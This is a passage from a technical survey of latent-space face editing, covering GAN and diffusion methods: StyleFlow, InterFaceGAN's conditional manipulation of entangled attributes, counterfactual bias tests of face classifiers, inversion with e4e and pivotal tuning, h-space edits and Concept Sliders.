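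Much of StyleFlow's gain on single edits comes from choosing which layers to edit rather than from following curved paths. For pose, the cosine similarity between the recogniser's outputs before and after the edit was 0.940 for InterFaceGAN, 0.952 for StyleFlow at all layers, and 0.966 for StyleFlow at chosen layers, so layer choice accounts for about half the improvement. For expression it accounts for about three-quarters, and GANSpace, which uses straight paths and chosen layers, beat StyleFlow (0.973 against 0.967). The flow matters more in the sequence of three edits, where it reached 90% acceptance even without choosing layers.

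Abdal and colleagues also report that replacing their curve with a straight line still gave better results than the competing methods. So the benefit seems to come largely from choosing an endpoint to suit each face. In extreme edits, though, the curve kept hairstyles, clothes and hats intact for longer.

StyleFlow takes 0.61 seconds per edit, whereas adding a vector takes almost no time. Based on the reported speed, training StyleFlow takes roughly two to five hours on one graphics card. Like InterFaceGAN, it also needs attribute labels.

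Balakrishnan and colleagues don't train anything. Their method works out a new direction at every step, using two matrices of derivatives. J_f describes how a small step δ changes the features to keep, such as the recogniser's output, and J_c describes how it changes everything the editor wants to vary. They look for the step of fixed length that satisfies

maximise ‖J_c δ‖², with ‖J_f δ‖² ≈ 0

This resembles SeFa's calculation, but it uses the finished image instead of the first layer's weights, and it holds only near the current code.

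Recalculating helps because a straight path drifts away from the original identity roughly in proportion to the square of its length. If one long step drifts by D, four steps a quarter as long each drift by D/16, for a total of D/4. In tests on 50 generated faces, recalculating reduced the change in identity without reducing the intended changes to hair or face shape. However, the tests seem to measure identity with the same recogniser that guided the path, so they are circular in the same way as re-scoring.

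Each step requires 513 generated images, one for the current code and one for a small change to each of its 512 numbers. That takes 15 to 50 seconds for a face. The extra work helped little with simple attributes. Edits to age, pose and smiling were about as good as those made along a straight line, and gender edits failed more often. Balakrishnan and colleagues explain that a small step often produces almost no change in gender, so the method has no direction to follow. They expect the same difficulty with glasses.

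Khrulkov and colleagues reach a similar view of faces, for which they consider straight edits good enough. Their own method trains a small network f to give the direction at every point:

dw/dt = f(w) / ‖f(w)‖

If f is constant, the path is a straight line, so the method can be compared directly with linear editing. On the rendered scenes, straight paths either failed to change the attribute for some codes or changed other attributes as well, and curved paths did better. Training takes about 30 minutes per attribute. The paper suggests that researchers relied on straight lines for so long because they mostly tested them on faces.

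Two other methods address the distance effect more directly. *Adaptive Nonlinear Latent Transformation for Conditional Face Editing* (2023) divides an edit into small steps, chooses each step's size and direction based on the current code, and uses a model of how codes are distributed to keep the path among likely codes. *Controllable GAN Synthesis Using Non-Rigid Structure-from-Motion* (2022) adds a penalty for changing the output of ArcFace, a face recogniser, and in its pictures faces keep their identity better when they turn or smile. Anyone who uses this penalty needs a different recogniser to check the result.

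### Choosing a strength and a layer

For a face edit with a fixed direction, the evidence supports this procedure:

1. Find where the face starts by computing nᵀz. In W, first compute nᵀw for several thousand random codes, then express the face's position as a number of standard deviations from their mean.
2. Choose an endpoint and work out α from it. Within 3 standard deviations the generator is on familiar ground, and 5 is a sensible outer limit in Z. W isn't Gaussian, so treat both figures there as rough guides. For comparison, *generate videos*, a script on Hugging Face for editing StyleGAN2 faces, suggests starting distances of 2 for a smile, 3 for pose or gender, and 4 for age.
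3. Generate a row of images at increasing α with all layers edited, and note where the attribute appears and where the person starts to change.
4. Repeat with only the layers that matter for the attribute, such as 0–3 for pose or 4–7 for age. Raise α if the effect is now too weak.
5. Compare the settings at equal attribute change, using a predictor that had no part in finding n. Keep the one that changes identity least, at the smallest α that does the job.
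6. If the person changes before the attribute is strong enough at every setting, try a method that adapts the edit to the face, such as StyleFlow.

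## Changing one attribute while keeping others fixed

Moving a PGGAN face along the age direction makes it look older but also more masculine. Adding glasses tends to have both effects too. This coupling of attributes is called entanglement, and choosing the strength and layers carefully doesn't always prevent it. (Steering vectors for language models also have side effects; see "Checking whether a steering vector works".) White dealt with entanglement by balancing the labelled examples before computing a direction. Conditional manipulation, which Shen and colleagues introduced in InterFaceGAN, corrects existing directions, so it needs no new examples.

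### Cosines and correlations

The cosine of the angle between two unit vectors is their dot product, n₁ᵀn₂. For two latent directions, it is how far a step of length 1 along the first moves a latent code along the second. The table compares the cosines that Shen and colleagues found in PGGAN with the correlations between the attribute scores of their 500,000 generated faces. The positive directions are toward older faces, male faces and faces with glasses.

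| Pair of attributes | Cosine between the directions | Correlation in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |

Pose and smiling are nearly independent of the other attributes. The largest cosine involving either is −0.10, between smiling and gender, and the rest are within 0.06 of zero. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.04, so most of these values are close to what chance would produce.

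A cosine of 0.49 is large enough to spoil an edit. If half of all faces lie on each side of the gender boundary, the average woman's code is 0.8 units from it. An ageing edit of α = 3 moves her code 3 × 0.49 = 1.47 units in the male direction, which puts it 0.67 units past the boundary.

The two columns agree because of how the linear model works. Suppose that two attributes have scores λ₁n₁ᵀz and λ₂n₂ᵀz. Their covariance is

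λ₁λ₂ n₁ᵀE[zzᵀ]n₂ = λ₁λ₂ n₁ᵀn₂

because E[zzᵀ], the covariance matrix of the codes in Z, is the identity. The scores have standard deviations λ₁ and λ₂, and dividing by these leaves n₁ᵀn₂. The correlation between two scores should therefore equal the cosine between their directions. Unlike Property 2, this prediction could have failed, so the agreement is real evidence for the linear model. All three correlations are slightly lower than the cosines, perhaps because errors by the attribute predictor add noise to the scores. Noise weakens a correlation without turning the directions.

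Shen and colleagues infer that the generator learned these associations from CelebA-HQ, in which older men are more likely to wear glasses. For the journal version, they also ran their predictor on the real photographs and found correlations very close to those in the generated faces. Because the same predictor scored both sets, any bias it has should affect them similarly. The comparison is therefore a fair test of whether the generator reproduced the correlations in its training data, but a poor guide to how the attributes are correlated in real people.

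Results from StyleGAN also suggest that generators learn correlations between attributes from their training data. Shen and colleagues found that smiling and gender were uncorrelated in CelebA-HQ but correlated in both FFHQ, StyleGAN's training set, and the faces StyleGAN generated. The two generators also differ in architecture, but it is unlikely that the architecture happened to produce the same correlation as the training photographs.

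### Conditional manipulation

To age a face without changing its gender, you need a direction that raises the age score and has no component along the gender direction. Let n₁ be the age direction and n₂ the gender direction, and subtract some multiple k of n₂ from n₁:

v = n₁ − kn₂

Moving along v leaves n₂ᵀz unchanged if n₂ᵀv = 0. Since n₂ has length 1, n₂ᵀv = n₁ᵀn₂ − k, so k must equal the cosine:

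v = n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂ = n₁ − 0.49n₂

This is conditional manipulation for one fixed attribute. The new vector has length √(1 − 0.49²), or about 0.87. Once you rescale it to length 1, each unit step along it moves the code only 0.87 units in the age direction, so you have to move about 1.15 times as far to get the same amount of ageing.

That extra distance is small, but it rises steeply as the cosine approaches 1. At a cosine of 0.95, an invented but plausible figure for heavy makeup and lipstick, the length falls to 0.31 and the edit has to go 3.2 times as far. The distance effect may then set in before the makeup is strong enough. If the two directions are identical, nothing is left after the subtraction. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that attributes sharing a subspace are hard to separate by projection, though they expect this to be rare in a high-dimensional space.

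With two attributes to hold fixed, the subtraction needs more care. Suppose you want to add glasses while keeping age and gender the same. The new direction is

v = n_glasses − a·n_age − b·n_gender

and it must be perpendicular to both n_age and n_gender. Taking the dot product with each gives two equations:

a + 0.49b = 0.38

0.49a + b = 0.52

The solution is a = 0.165 and b = 0.439. The corrected vector has length 0.84, so the edit has to go about 1.19 times as far as an ordinary glasses edit.

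Shen and colleagues use the two equations to subtract the glasses direction's projection onto the plane spanned by the age and gender directions. Subtracting 0.38 of the age direction and 0.52 of the gender direction separately would remove too much, because the two directions overlap. Removing 0.52 of the gender direction also removes 0.52 × 0.49 = 0.25 of the age direction, on top of the 0.38 already removed. The dot product would be −0.25 with age and −0.19 with gender, when both should be zero, so the edit would add glasses but also make the face younger and more feminine.

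In the published examples, the ordinary age edit turned a woman into an older man, while the corrected edit kept her a woman. Adding glasses also changed age and gender, and projecting those two directions out of the glasses direction prevented this. The examples cover only a few faces, so they show that the correction can work but not how often it does.

Projection guarantees only that n₂ᵀz stays the same. PGGAN's flat gender boundary misclassifies about one ordinary face in six, and any aspect of gender that the boundary doesn't capture can still change during the edit.

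### Re-scoring the other attributes

Shen and colleagues also used their re-scoring test to measure the side effects of ordinary edits. The table gives the average changes for the three entangled attributes.

| Generator and space | Attribute edited | Change in age score | Change in gender score | Change in glasses score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN, Z | Age | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| PGGAN, Z | Gender | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
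| PGGAN, Z | Eyeglasses | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| StyleGAN, Z | Age | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| StyleGAN, Z | Gender | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| StyleGAN, Z | Eyeglasses | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| StyleGAN, W | Age | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| StyleGAN, W | Gender | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| StyleGAN, W | Eyeglasses | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.41 |

PGGAN's glasses edit is the worst of them. It raises the gender score, where higher means more male, by 0.37 and the glasses score by only 0.24.

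The side effects are also asymmetric. In PGGAN, adding glasses raises the age score by 0.19, while ageing a face raises the glasses score by only 0.08. The cosine between the two directions can't show this, because n₁ᵀn₂ equals n₂ᵀn₁. Shen and colleagues treat the asymmetry as extra information about how the attributes are entangled.

Much of it may come from the scores having different scales. In the linear model, a step of α along the age direction raises the glasses score by 0.38αλ_glasses, and an equal step along the glasses direction raises the age score by 0.38αλ_age. If all the edits were equally long, λ is proportional to the rise from editing an attribute directly, which is 0.24 for glasses and 0.50 for age. Dividing each side effect by the matching direct effect gives

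ageing's effect on glasses: 0.08/0.24 = 0.33

the effect of glasses on age: 0.19/0.50 = 0.38

These are nearly equal, and both are close to the cosine of 0.38, so the age and glasses directions in PGGAN seem about equally entangled both ways. The glasses score just changes little with every edit, probably because most PGGAN faces start far from wearing glasses.

The ratios match the cosine less closely for gender. The ratio is 0.35/0.59 = 0.59 for the effect of ageing on gender and 0.20/0.50 = 0.40 for the effect of gender on age, while the cosine is 0.49. Some mismatch is unavoidable because the scores have a ceiling.

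In W, the same calculation gives 0.49 for the effect of ageing on glasses and 0.17 for the effect of glasses on age. This asymmetry is in the opposite direction from the previous one, and a difference in scale can't explain it.

### Perpendicular directions that still interfere

In StyleGAN, edits seem to affect other attributes less in W than in Z. Ageing a face raises the gender score by 0.18 in Z and only 0.03 in W, and Shen and colleagues found that almost all the attribute directions in W were perpendicular to one another. However, ageing a face in W still adds glasses. Conditional manipulation can't prevent this because the cosine between the age and glasses directions is almost zero, which leaves almost nothing to subtract. In Z, where the two directions overlap, conditional manipulation removed the glasses from Shen and colleagues' example of an ageing face.

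Shen and colleagues suggest that W stores some combinations of attributes from the training data as a single "style". On this account, StyleGAN learned an age direction that includes glasses, even though that direction is perpendicular to the separate one for glasses. In the journal version, they call W "over-disentangled" and point out that the cosines between its attribute directions do not match the correlations in the training photographs, although they did in PGGAN.

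The mismatch by itself doesn't call for a special explanation. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the codes, N the matrix whose columns are the attribute directions, and Λ the diagonal matrix of the λs. The covariance matrix of the scores is then

ΛNᵀΣNΛ

Shen and colleagues derive this for Z, where Σ is the identity, so the formula simplifies to ΛNᵀNΛ. If the directions are perpendicular, their scores are uncorrelated and, because the codes are Gaussian, independent. In W, Σ stays in the formula, so perpendicular directions can have correlated scores.

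For example, take a two-dimensional space with

n₁ = (1, 1)/√2, n₂ = (1, −1)/√2 and Σ = diag(4, 1)

The directions are perpendicular because n₁ᵀn₂ = 0. The covariance between the two positions is n₁ᵀΣn₂ = (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, and each position has a variance of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. Their correlation is therefore 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. The two attributes tend to rise and fall together because both increase with the first component, which varies more than the second. Age and glasses could likewise be correlated in StyleGAN's faces even though their directions are perpendicular.

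This explains the correlation among random faces, but not the changes during an edit. If the glasses score depended only on n₂ᵀw, a step perpendicular to n₂ would leave it unchanged whatever Σ was. Ageing raised the score by 0.20, so the flat boundary for glasses must miss part of what makes StyleGAN generate them. One possibility is a coupled style, which could also be described roughly as a curved boundary that a face crosses more easily as it gets older. Adding glasses wouldn't then have to add much age, which fits the asymmetry in W.

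An editor could correct for the measured side effect instead of the angle. On average, the age edit in W raises the glasses score by 0.20 and the glasses edit raises it by 0.41. Subtracting 0.49 of a glasses edit from each age edit should therefore cancel the new glasses:

0.20 − 0.49 × 0.41 ≈ 0

The age score would still rise by 0.54 − 0.49 × 0.09, or about 0.50. This estimate uses average scores, and the method hasn't been tested. It also isn't suitable for faces that already have glasses, because it might remove them. Another option is to edit single StyleSpace channels, which changed other attributes less than InterFaceGAN's directions did in Wu and colleagues' tests.

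### Edited faces as tests of a classifier

Entanglement does more harm when researchers use edited faces in experiments. To test whether an attribute affects a classifier's output, a researcher can change that attribute in a picture and run the classifier again. If nothing else in the picture changed, the attribute caused any difference in the result. Comparing ordinary photographs is less direct because people who differ in one attribute usually differ in others.

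Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, tested a smile detector in this way. They trained the detector and a small progressively grown GAN on CelebA, then trained an encoder to estimate the codes of labelled photographs. For each attribute, they fitted a linear classifier to 800 codes with it and 800 without it, and used the classifier direction d. They balanced smiling across the two groups so that d wouldn't include a smile, and balanced the "male" label as well. If f is the detector's score, the quantity they measured is

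S = E[f(G(z + λd)) − f(G(z))]

where λ is now the edit strength and runs from −1 to 1. These are small edits, of at most one standard deviation.

The smile detector's score changed roughly in proportion to λ for attributes such as youth and heavy makeup, and changed more for faces whose scores were already near the decision threshold. In some examples, the classification flipped even though the mouth looked almost the same. That suggests a bias, since makeup shouldn't affect whether a face is classified as smiling.

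But the makeup edit sometimes changed hair length or added or removed a beard. Suppose the detector ignores makeup, but longer hair raises its score by 0.10. If the makeup edit gives 40% of faces longer hair, S is 0.04, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the detector responds to makeup. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that a large S can mean either that the classifier is sensitive to the attribute or that the edit changed something else, and they propose asking people which differences they notice between the two pictures. They inspected the pictures themselves but left a large study with human judges for later.

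Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, object that this kind of test assumes a generator can change one attribute at a time. That would require training data without correlations between attributes, which is almost never available. They used projection to reduce the unwanted changes, then had people label whatever changes were left:

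1. Human annotators, rather than a classifier, labelled 5,000 random StyleGAN2 faces. A classifier's own biases could otherwise have entered the directions.
2. Balakrishnan and colleagues found a direction for each attribute in StyleGAN2's intermediate space and made it perpendicular to the boundary normals of all the other attributes.
3. They generated 1,000 groups of eight faces, covering every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance.
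4. Annotators labelled all 8,000 faces, and these labels replaced the intended ones. If the edit aimed for a woman but people saw a man, the face counted as a man.
5. A logistic regression predicted the tested classifier's errors from all the labelled attributes together, so that a leftover change in, say, makeup would not count as an effect of hair length.

This took 520,000 judgements, with five people judging each of eight properties. The judgements cost about $6,200 at 1.2 cents each, and the annotators finished in around ten hours.

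After projection, shortening the hair no longer visibly made faces more masculine. Projection made little difference to the skin-colour edit, whose direction was already nearly perpendicular to the others. So projection can be useful outside Z when two directions overlap, even though it failed with age and glasses in StyleGAN's W.

Balakrishnan and colleagues applied the method to two gender classifiers and compared the results with those from the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of photographs of politicians from Scandinavia and Africa. On the real photographs, both classifiers made many more errors on dark-skinned women than on any other group. On the generated faces, skin colour had a negligible effect on errors, but hair length, age, facial hair, makeup and gender did affect them. The researchers suggest that the results differ because very few light-skinned women in the benchmark have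 short hair, so if a classifier tends to mistake short-haired women for men, most of its errors will be on dark-skinned women.

The benchmark results suggest reducing the errors by adding more dark-skinned women to the training data, while the generated faces suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin colour. The error rate is still higher for the dark-skinned women in the benchmark, whichever feature causes it. The benchmark measures how often a classifier fails on a group of people, and the generated faces show which feature of the picture makes it fail.

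The claim that skin colour has no effect is also less secure than the rest, because some side effects survived the projection. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, which could have helped the classifiers recognise him as a man and hidden any errors caused by long hair. The annotators did at least label beards, but they did not label earrings, which tended to appear when the edit turned dark-skinned men into dark-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that a classifier might use the earrings to do unusually well on these women. If it did, the test would underestimate a bias against dark-skinned women, which is the bias it failed to find. The researchers suggest labelling earrings so that the projection can remove them.

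## Editing a real photograph, and the move to diffusion models

The edits in the last few sections mostly start from faces that a generator made, so the editor already has their codes. To edit a real photograph, the editor must first invert it, which means finding a code from which the generator reproduces it. The quality of the edited photograph depends largely on how well the inversion works.

### Inversion by optimisation and by encoder

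One way to find the code is to search for it. Start from any code, generate a face, compare it with the photograph x, and adjust the code by gradient descent while the generator G stays fixed. In its simplest form, the search solves

minimise over w: ‖x − G(w)‖²

This compares the two images pixel by pixel, which is a poor match for what people notice, since a strand of hair that moves by a few pixels counts as a large error. Roich, Mokady and colleagues (2021), in *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images*, use a version developed for StyleGAN2:

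minimise over w and noise: LPIPS(x, G(w, noise)) + λ·R(noise)

LPIPS measures how different two images look by comparing the features a trained image network computes from them. The search also adjusts StyleGAN's random noise inputs, and the penalty R stops the noise from storing parts of the face that belong in the code.

The alternative is to train an encoder, which outputs a code in one pass. Shen and colleagues tried both approaches with InterFaceGAN's directions. Optimisation took about 3 minutes per photograph and the encoder took less than 0.1 seconds, but optimisation kept more of the person's identity and fine detail. They tested optimisation on StyleGAN and the encoder on LIA, a model that comes with its own encoder, so the generators may account for some of the difference in quality.

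Neither approach can be expected to recover every photograph exactly. Shen and colleagues point out that a GAN doesn't learn the full variety of real faces, so some faces have no code that reproduces them.

### Faithful codes that edit badly

In StyleGAN, one way around this limit is to search W+ instead of W. W+ has 18 times as many numbers to adjust, so the reconstruction is much better, but edits work less well.

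Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021), in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, explain this by distinguishing two ways in which a W+ code can differ from those the generator received in training. Its 18 component codes can differ from one another, whereas in training they are normally the same. Each one can also be a list of numbers that the mapping network would never produce. They add that the space is so large that many images have more than one code. A search that only minimises reconstruction error won't necessarily find one that edits well.

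To demonstrate this, they generated a picture of a car from a code in W, then inverted it into W+ to get a second code that produced nearly the same picture. When they applied the same edits to both codes, the car from W changed as intended, but the car from W+ came out warped. Since the starting pictures looked alike, the warping must have come from the second code's position in the latent space.

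Tov and colleagues therefore built an encoder, e4e (short for "encoder for editing"), that stays close to W. It outputs a single code w and a set of offsets, so that the layers receive

w, w + Δ₁, w + Δ₂, …, w + Δ₁₇

For the first 20,000 training steps, all the offsets are zero. Training then lets one more offset vary every 2,000 steps, with a penalty on the offsets' lengths. A second network, like a GAN's discriminator, is trained to distinguish the encoder's codes from real outputs of the mapping network, which pushes each code towards the distribution of W.

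The table compares e4e on faces with the same encoder trained without these two pressures, which for faces is an earlier encoder called pSp.

| Measure | Without the pressures | e4e |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the 18 codes from their average | 324.76 | 20.18 |
| Distance from the true code, for generated faces | 364.51 | 57.67 |
| Reconstruction error (LPIPS) | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Reconstruction judged more realistic | 43.67% | 56.33% |
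| Edited face judged more realistic | 14.33% | 85.67% |

The first row is not very informative, because e4e's training penalises the distance it measures. For the second row, Tov and colleagues drew 5,000 random codes from W, generated a face from each and encoded the faces again. The unconstrained encoder's error was six times as large as e4e's, even though W contained a code that produced each face.

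The last two rows come from 87 people who chose the more realistic of two pictures. They only slightly preferred e4e's pictures before the edit and strongly preferred them afterwards, as you would expect if codes far from W produce realistic pictures until they are edited. Because they judged only realism, they could still have preferred an edited face that no longer resembled the person.

Automatic measures were less helpful. Different encoders did better on FID and SWD, two standard scores of realism for the edited faces. Tov and colleagues also proposed a consistency test, in which they edit a code, generate the picture, encode it, undo the edit and measure how far the result is from the original code. The average distance was 54.67 without the pressures and 22.32 with them. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the unconstrained encoder spreads its codes much more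 widely, so an error of the same relative size gives a larger distance.

### Pivotal tuning

If no code in W reproduces the photograph, an editor can change the generator until one does. Roich and colleagues compare this to throwing a dart and then moving the board to make up for a near miss. Their method, pivotal tuning, works as follows:

1. Invert the photograph into W by optimisation. The resulting code, the pivot, gives a similar face but not quite the right person.
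2. Hold the pivot fixed and adjust the generator's weights for 350 steps to reduce LPIPS and the pixel error between its output and the photograph.
3. Add a latent direction to the pivot and run the adjusted generator.

The directions come from the original generator, so the method only works if they remain usable after the weights change. They did in tests with InterFaceGAN, GANSpace and StyleCLIP edits, presumably because the pivot is already close to the right face and the weights don't have to change much. When Roich and colleagues used the average code or a random one as the pivot, the reconstructions were much worse.

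They compared four inversion methods on 1,000 photographs from CelebA-HQ. Similarity here is the score of a face-recognition network, and higher means more alike.

| Measure | W | W+ | e4e | Pivotal tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the reconstruction | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Head rotation from one fixed edit | 15° | 11.15° | 14.6° | 14.86° |
| Similarity after a single edit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
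| Similarity after three edits in a row | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Similarity after a 5° rotation | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Similarity after a 10° rotation | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The second row shows the loss of editability in W+, where the same step turns a head about a quarter less than in W. Part of W+'s apparent success at preserving identity therefore comes from changing the face less. Pivotal tuning gives nearly the full rotation and the best reconstruction.

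Pivotal tuning's lead over W+ in the recogniser's score is 0.05 for the same step, but when the edits are equally strong it shrinks to 0.02 at 5° and 0.01 at 10°. On an ordinary celebrity photograph, W+ with a larger α can therefore score almost as well. Pivotal tuning has a clearer advantage in detail, with a reconstruction error (LPIPS) of 0.09 against 0.34 for W+, and in difficult pictures. It preserved face paint, hands in front of the face and heavy makeup, which the other methods did not.

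An edited e4e face scores 0.79 for similarity and the unedited reconstruction scores 0.75, which is odd because an edit is unlikely to bring a face closer to the original photograph. The editing tests may have compared each edited face with its reconstruction instead of with the original photograph. If so, the editing scores exclude whatever was already lost in inversion and understate the advantage of pivotal tuning.

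Tuning the weights for one face can spoil faces elsewhere in the latent space. Roich and colleagues limit this by penalising changes to the images that other codes produce. Each of these codes lies 30 units from the pivot, in the direction of a random point in W. With this penalty, they tuned one generator to reproduce 12 people. The procedure takes less than 3 minutes per photograph, about as long as ordinary optimisation, but it produces a separate set of weights for each person or group.

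The choice of pivot still involves the same trade-off. *Cycle Encoding of a StyleGAN Encoder for Improved Reconstruction and Editability* (2022) reports that a longer search in step 1 makes the final reconstruction more accurate but the face harder to edit. The paper trains an encoder to supply the pivot instead.

### Training a network on edited pairs

Shen and colleagues also tried a route that needs no inversion at all. They used InterFaceGAN to make before-and-after pictures of generated faces, then trained pix2pixHD, a network that turns one image into another, to reproduce the change. A photograph can go straight into such a network. For each attribute they:

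1. moved many random codes along the direction, re-scored the faces, and kept 10,000 pairs in which the score had changed most;
2. trained pix2pixHD to return its input unchanged;
3. trained that network further to turn each "before" picture into its "after" picture;
4. blended the weights of the two networks to get edits of intermediate strength.

The trained network was fast and preserved identity better than the encoder. It could also generalise beyond its training examples. The gender network was trained only to turn women into men, but when Shen and colleagues gave it photographs of men, it added a moustache.

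Edits to eyeglasses and gender worked well, edits to smiling worked less well, and edits to pose didn't work at all. Pix2pixHD is good at repainting parts of a picture in place, but a smile has to move the lips, and turning a head moves nearly everything. The method also needs a new network for every attribute, and any entanglement in the direction carries over into the training pairs. If the glasses vector also ages people, the network will learn to add glasses and age the face.

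If θ₀ stands for the weights of the unchanged-output network and θ₁ for those of the editing network, the blend in step 4 is

θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

so the edit adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the weights rather than to a code. Later work on diffusion models does this too.

### Diffusion models and their many latent spaces

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many steps. During training, a program mixes each image x₀ with Gaussian noise ε,

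xₜ = √(1 − βₜ)·x₀ + √βₜ·ε

where a larger βₜ means more noise, and a network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. Its training minimises

‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, c, t)‖²

Here θ is the network's weights, t is the step, and c is any extra input, usually a text prompt. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise x_T, predicts the noise in it, removes some of that noise, and repeats.

StyleGAN makes a face from a single code, whereas a diffusion model has a latent space for every timestep, according to *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (2024). The starting noise isn't organised by meaning, so it isn't a useful code for editing, though it seems the natural equivalent of a GAN's code. DDIM, a deterministic version of the diffusion process, runs in both directions and can trace a photograph back to this noise. GANs have no such route back. The paper also describes a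 study of colour in which distances between colours in StyleGAN's latent space matched human perception, while those in diffusion models did not.

Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Autoencoders*, trained a diffusion model together with an encoder. The encoder produces a code that records what is in the picture, and a second code records the random detail. The model can reconstruct a photograph almost exactly from the two codes, and adding a vector to the first code makes a real face older, smiling or wavy-haired. However, this method requires training a special model.

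### Adding a vector to the inner activations

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, edited images from pretrained diffusion models by changing activations inside the denoising network. This network is usually a U-Net, which shrinks the image through a series of layers to a small, deep representation and then expands it again. Kwon and colleagues made their edits at the narrowest point, whose activations they call h-space.

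*Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) sets out the procedure. First run DDIM backwards to turn the photograph into noise. Then generate the image again, but during the steps that settle its general content, replace the activation hₜ with hₜ + Δhₜ. Each denoising step combines a guess at the finished picture, Pₜ, with a term Dₜ that carries the remaining noise, and only the guess receives the changed activation:

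xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · Pₜ(using hₜ + Δhₜ) + Dₜ(using hₜ)

where ᾱₜ₋₁ is a fixed number for each step. Kwon and colleagues applied this to three kinds of diffusion model and to pictures of faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and painted portraits. They report that h-space is homogeneous, linear and consistent across timesteps, which are the properties that let a single vector serve for many images, strengths and steps.

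Treating Pₜ and Dₜ differently means running the U-Net twice at every step. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) found that the different treatment mainly makes the edit stronger. Adding the vector in the ordinary way with a larger multiplier gave very similar pictures with half the computation, so the results seem to come mostly from the location of the edit rather than from treating Pₜ and Dₜ differently.

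The same paper finds directions for a single image with a calculation much like SeFa's. It takes the matrix J of derivatives of the predicted noise with respect to h and finds the directions that change the prediction most. These are the top eigenvectors of JᵀJ, where SeFa used AᵀA. The directions vary with the image and the timestep because J does, whereas SeFa's A is a fixed matrix of weights. *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) also computes directions locally, but adds them to the noisy image xₜ itself at chosen steps.

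Of all the image methods, editing h-space is the closest to activation steering, which also adds a vector at an inner layer.

### Concept Sliders

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, change the weights instead. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to adjust a large network. For a layer with a weight matrix W₀, it learns two thin matrices B and A and uses

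W = W₀ + αBA

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but a rank-4 change to them takes only 8,000 numbers. The user can change the edit strength α after training, including to negative values.

When the rank is 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. For an input x, the layer outputs W₀x + αB(Ax), where Ax is a number. So a rank-1 slider adds a multiple of the fixed vector B to the layer's output. This is similar to adding a fixed direction, but more flexible, because the multiple depends on the input and sliders of higher rank add several such vectors.

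To train one, Gandikota and colleagues write a prompt for what they want more of, c₊, and one for what they want less of, c₋. They train the adjusted model to predict

ε(cₜ) + η Σₚ [ε(c₊, p) − ε(c₋, p)]

where each ε is the original model's noise prediction for a prompt, cₜ is the subject (such as "person"), and η sets the size of the change. The list p contains things to hold constant. For an age slider it might be the names of races, so that each comparison is between an old and a young person of the same race. White balanced his photographs for the same reason, and here it takes only a few extra words.

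Gandikota and colleagues compared sliders on Stable Diffusion XL with Prompt-to-Prompt, which edits one image at a time by rewriting its prompt. They used CLIP to measure how much closer each edit brought the image to the edited text, and LPIPS to measure side effects. The age slider raised the CLIP score by 3.93, compared with 1.10 for Prompt-to-Prompt, and changed the picture less (an LPIPS of 0.06 against 0.15). For the rust edit, the CLIP gains were about equal (7.60 for the slider and 7.67 for Prompt-to-Prompt), but the slider's LPIPS was lower (0.09 against 0.25). LPIPS counts every visible change, wanted or not, and neither metric measures whether a face still belongs to the same person. The sliders change the picture less partly because they stay off during the first denoising steps, which fix the layout.

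Before-and-after pictures can replace the prompts when an attribute is hard to describe. A slider trained on pairs of faces with small and large eyes enlarged the eye area by up to 2.75 times. Gandikota and colleagues also trained sliders on image pairs to transfer directions from StyleSpace. The directions came from a face generator, but the sliders worked on other kinds of picture too. Shen and colleagues had used a similar method with pix2pixHD, a much less capable model.

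### Directions between personalised models

Further training on a few photographs of a person lets a diffusion model draw that person in new scenes. The person's identity is then stored in the model's weights. *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) examines whether such weights form a space with its own directions. The researchers trained more than 60,000 personalised models, each on one identity, and treated each model's weights as a point. They call the resulting space weights2weights and describe it as a "meta-latent space" because each point is a model rather than an image.

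The editor moves a model's weights through this space to produce a new model of an altered person. The change should carry over to every picture the new model generates, whereas an ordinary edit changes only one. To invert a single photograph, the method searches the space for weights that reproduce the person, and the authors report that this works even for images unlike those used to build the space. Pivotal tuning also personalises the weights, but it makes the edit in W. The authors found similar spaces for dog breeds and types of car. The method requires training tens of thousands of models first.

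### Face editing in 2025 and 2026

Text-instructed editors have removed much of the need for this work. Gandikota and colleagues describe an early one, InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model trained to take an image and a written instruction together. Because the photograph is itself an input, a user with a single request such as "add glasses" doesn't have to label faces, fit a boundary or find the photograph's latent code.

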